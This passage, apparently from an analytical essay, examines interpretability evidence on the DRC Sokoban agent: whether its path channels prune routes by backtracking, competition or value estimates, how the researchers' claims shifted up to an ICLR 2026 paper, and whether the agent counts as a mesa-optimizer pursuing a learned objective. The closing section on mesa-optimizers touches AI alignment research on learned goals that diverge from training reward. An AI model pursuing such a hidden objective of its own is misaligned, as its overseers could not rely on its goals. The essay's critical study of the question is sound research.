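Filling could still be part of what DRC does, if it works on the routes of one box at a time. It would explain why walls produce negative activation that spreads backward, without assuming a list of earlier choices. But it also predicts that dead ends turn negative whether or not a path has reached them, while the wall signal in DRC seems to appear only when a path triggers it. Filling also predicts that the correct route is available from the start, but DRC begins with an almost empty map. The correct route also failed to form when the researchers made the wall squares positive,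 though that result has the problem described earlier.

A reasonable compromise is that the network fills dead ends only in paths it has drawn itself. In a network that updates every square at once, this is close to backtracking in the loose sense. To distinguish this from ordinary filling, researchers could record L2H9 at dead ends that no path has reached. Strong negative values there would favour ordinary filling.

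### Competition, new images and flipping arrows

Competition between directions could also remove a branch without any signal from a wall. If so, the winning branch should already be active when the losing one starts to fade, and the losing branch may be a good route, as in the level with two equal routes.

Competition fits the short-term channels fairly well, since making a negative neighbour positive stopped the fading in only about half of the selected cases there. It fits the long-term channels less well, because the same change stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases even though those channels don't take part in the known competition. The sign flip at D3 can't rule out competition, since a positive value at the wall would also help the failed branch to win.

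New images could also cause the pruning. If the agent was moving in the backtrack level, the network received four new images between the picture of the failed branch and the picture of the correct route. If these images caused the pruning, paths should change just after an image arrives, mostly near squares that look different. The encoder's direct reach is short, so new images would not easily explain a change near the target if the agent was far from it. Taufeeque and colleagues don't say where the agent was.

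The results from thinking steps and from erasing the path channels' memory rule out new images as the explanation for the agent's planning in general. But neither result shows what caused this particular change of route.

Some revisions may also be artefacts of the probes, which show only the highest-scoring option. If the score for "right" drops from 2.1 to 1.9 while "never" stays at 2.0, the arrow disappears, though almost nothing has changed in the network. This could explain some of Bush and colleagues' examples, which show arrows but not scores. Plotting the scores over time would show whether it does.

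A probe can't have produced the apparent pruning in the backtrack level, because the pictures show the path channels' activations directly. The search of 512 levels also used activations, and counted only drops of more than half in one step. But the description gives no minimum size, so a drop from 0.04 to 0.01 might also count.

Three experiments on the backtrack level would separate most of these explanations. The table shows whether each one predicts that the branch to D3 will still disappear:

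| Experiment | Wall signal | Competition alone | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the wall squares near D3 to zero | no | yes | yes |
| Hold the game still from step 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Delete the weights through which directions compete | yes | no | yes |

The cause may be a combination of the wall signal and competition. Taufeeque and colleagues' account depends on both, since a weakened "down" at D1 is supposed to let "right" take over. If both are involved, deleting the competing weights might change what replaces the failed branch without changing how the branch shrinks.

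### Are the activations values?

Pruning could also be a side effect of value estimates settling at every square. Each activation would then estimate how good it is to push a box in a given direction from a given square. Estimates near a dead end would fall, and the drop would spread back to the junction. As the maze example showed, value iteration can look like a retreat if the values start too high. DRC's map starts nearly empty, but its extension kernels give new squares a high activation before it is clear that the path leads anywhere, which could have a similar effect.

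Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a Q function, which partly supports this reading. The direction with the highest activation tends to win the competition, much as an agent with a Q function picks the move with the highest value.

The clearest problem is the length of a route. In the level where they gave the network two unfinished routes, it chose 13 squares over 7 when both had two squares missing. Suppose that this was the only box and that the agent could push it all the way without walking around it. With FAR.AI's rewards and discount, a route of $n$ pushes is worth

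$$11 \times 0.97^{\,n-1} - 0.1\,\frac{1-0.97^n}{1-0.97},$$

where 11 is the reward for placing the last box and finishing the level. The 7-push route is worth about 8.5 and the 13-push route about 6.5. Accurate values would therefore favour the short route by a wide margin. Taufeeque and colleagues accept this point.

The fading of activation along very long paths didn't make the network choose the shorter route here, although it looks a little like discounting.

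Competition between routes also counts against this reading. Two equally good routes should keep equal values, but the network suppresses one of them in the short-term channels. The activations then show which route the network kept, but not how good the suppressed one was.

A plain value calculation also wouldn't delay the better branch until the worse one failed. The sign flip at D3 suggests that the correct route depends on what happens to the failed one, but that evidence is weak for the reasons already given, and values combined with competition would also produce this dependence. "Value-like" is therefore a fair description of activations that measure how strongly the network favours a push, as long as they aren't taken as estimates of reward.

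The failed search for route values in the Sokoban planning paper doesn't rule this out, because Taufeeque and colleagues were looking for a separate estimate of future reward for each route.

The researchers also averaged each channel over the whole board, which keeps the channel's overall activity but discards its location. A probe on these averages explained 95.2% to 99.5% of the variation in the critic's estimate, nearly as much as a probe on the full layer. That fits their suspicion that the probe was only picking up the number of squares still to cross. This number predicts reward well, but the network can't use it to choose between two routes.

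### How the claims changed

In July 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues announced their agent on the forum LessWrong with the words "We have replicated the mesa-optimizer that Guez et al. (2019) found". A mesa-optimizer is, roughly, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal search. Guez and colleagues hadn't used the term, which came into use a few months after their paper. FAR.AI's own version of the post also includes the more cautious claim that the benefit of thinking time suggests the agent is planning.

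By May 2025, the Sokoban planning paper listed a "lack of explicit search" among its findings, with low confidence, but it also described the plan's improvement as "akin to doing a heuristic search".

A month later, the first version of the path-channels paper had "learned search" in its title and described a value function. This apparent reversal followed new evidence. The researchers had moved from using probes to studying the network's weights, and in the level with two equal routes they found much of what they had been missing: two routes present at once and a competition that removes one of them.

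The pruning doesn't quite satisfy the paper's own definition of search, which requires the network to pick the plan with the best predicted outcome. In the two-route level, neither route had a better outcome, and a small bias in the weights decided which one the network kept. In the level with the 7- and 13-square routes, the network could keep the worse one.

The claims are more cautious in the version published at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. Its title no longer mentions "learned search" or the value function, and its abstract refers to "a form of backtracking" in a "planning-like algorithm". The researchers now say that the extension kernels represent only part of a transition model. In the discussion, they write that the path channels "bear similarities" to a value function, and they list ways the channels differ from one.

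These changes mostly bring the wording closer to the evidence. "Planning-like" is a good description of a process that builds and revises routes without clearly comparing their outcomes. "A form of backtracking" still goes further than the tests support, unless "form" is meant very loosely.

### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues make a stronger claim in the ICLR paper's discussion than in its abstract. They write that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They describe a mesa-optimizer as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and point to DRC's planning process and learned value function.

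This description is looser than the original one. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for learned systems that search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Whether DRC qualifies therefore depends on both its search and its objective.

Some evidence supports the claim. The network builds routes for levels it has never seen, including some with more boxes and larger boards than in training, so it isn't just recalling a stored answer for each position. Its plan also affects what the agent does. It consistently directs boxes towards targets, which makes it natural to say it has a goal.

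The evidence for an explicit objective is much weaker. Nobody has found a part of the network that scores whole plans or outcomes and uses those scores to choose between them. Paths start at targets because the encoder's weights produce positive activation near targets. That may be enough to get boxes onto targets without the network representing "boxes on targets" as a goal.

Taufeeque and colleagues use the missing length penalty as part of their case, saying it makes the learned value function differ harmlessly from the training reward. A system with its own objective could well differ from its training reward in this way, but we would see the same mismatch if the activations weren't values at all. To support the stronger reading, researchers would need to show that the network's choices follow some objective across many levels, including levels where the first route to connect is the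 worse one by that objective.

By the looser description, the 2023 maze network might qualify too. The researcher who studied it said its procedure was technically a learned optimizer, since it can connect any start to any goal, but thought its range of goals was too limited to reveal much about more capable systems. DRC solves a far harder problem, but its only known goal is to put boxes on targets, so its known range of goals is no wider.
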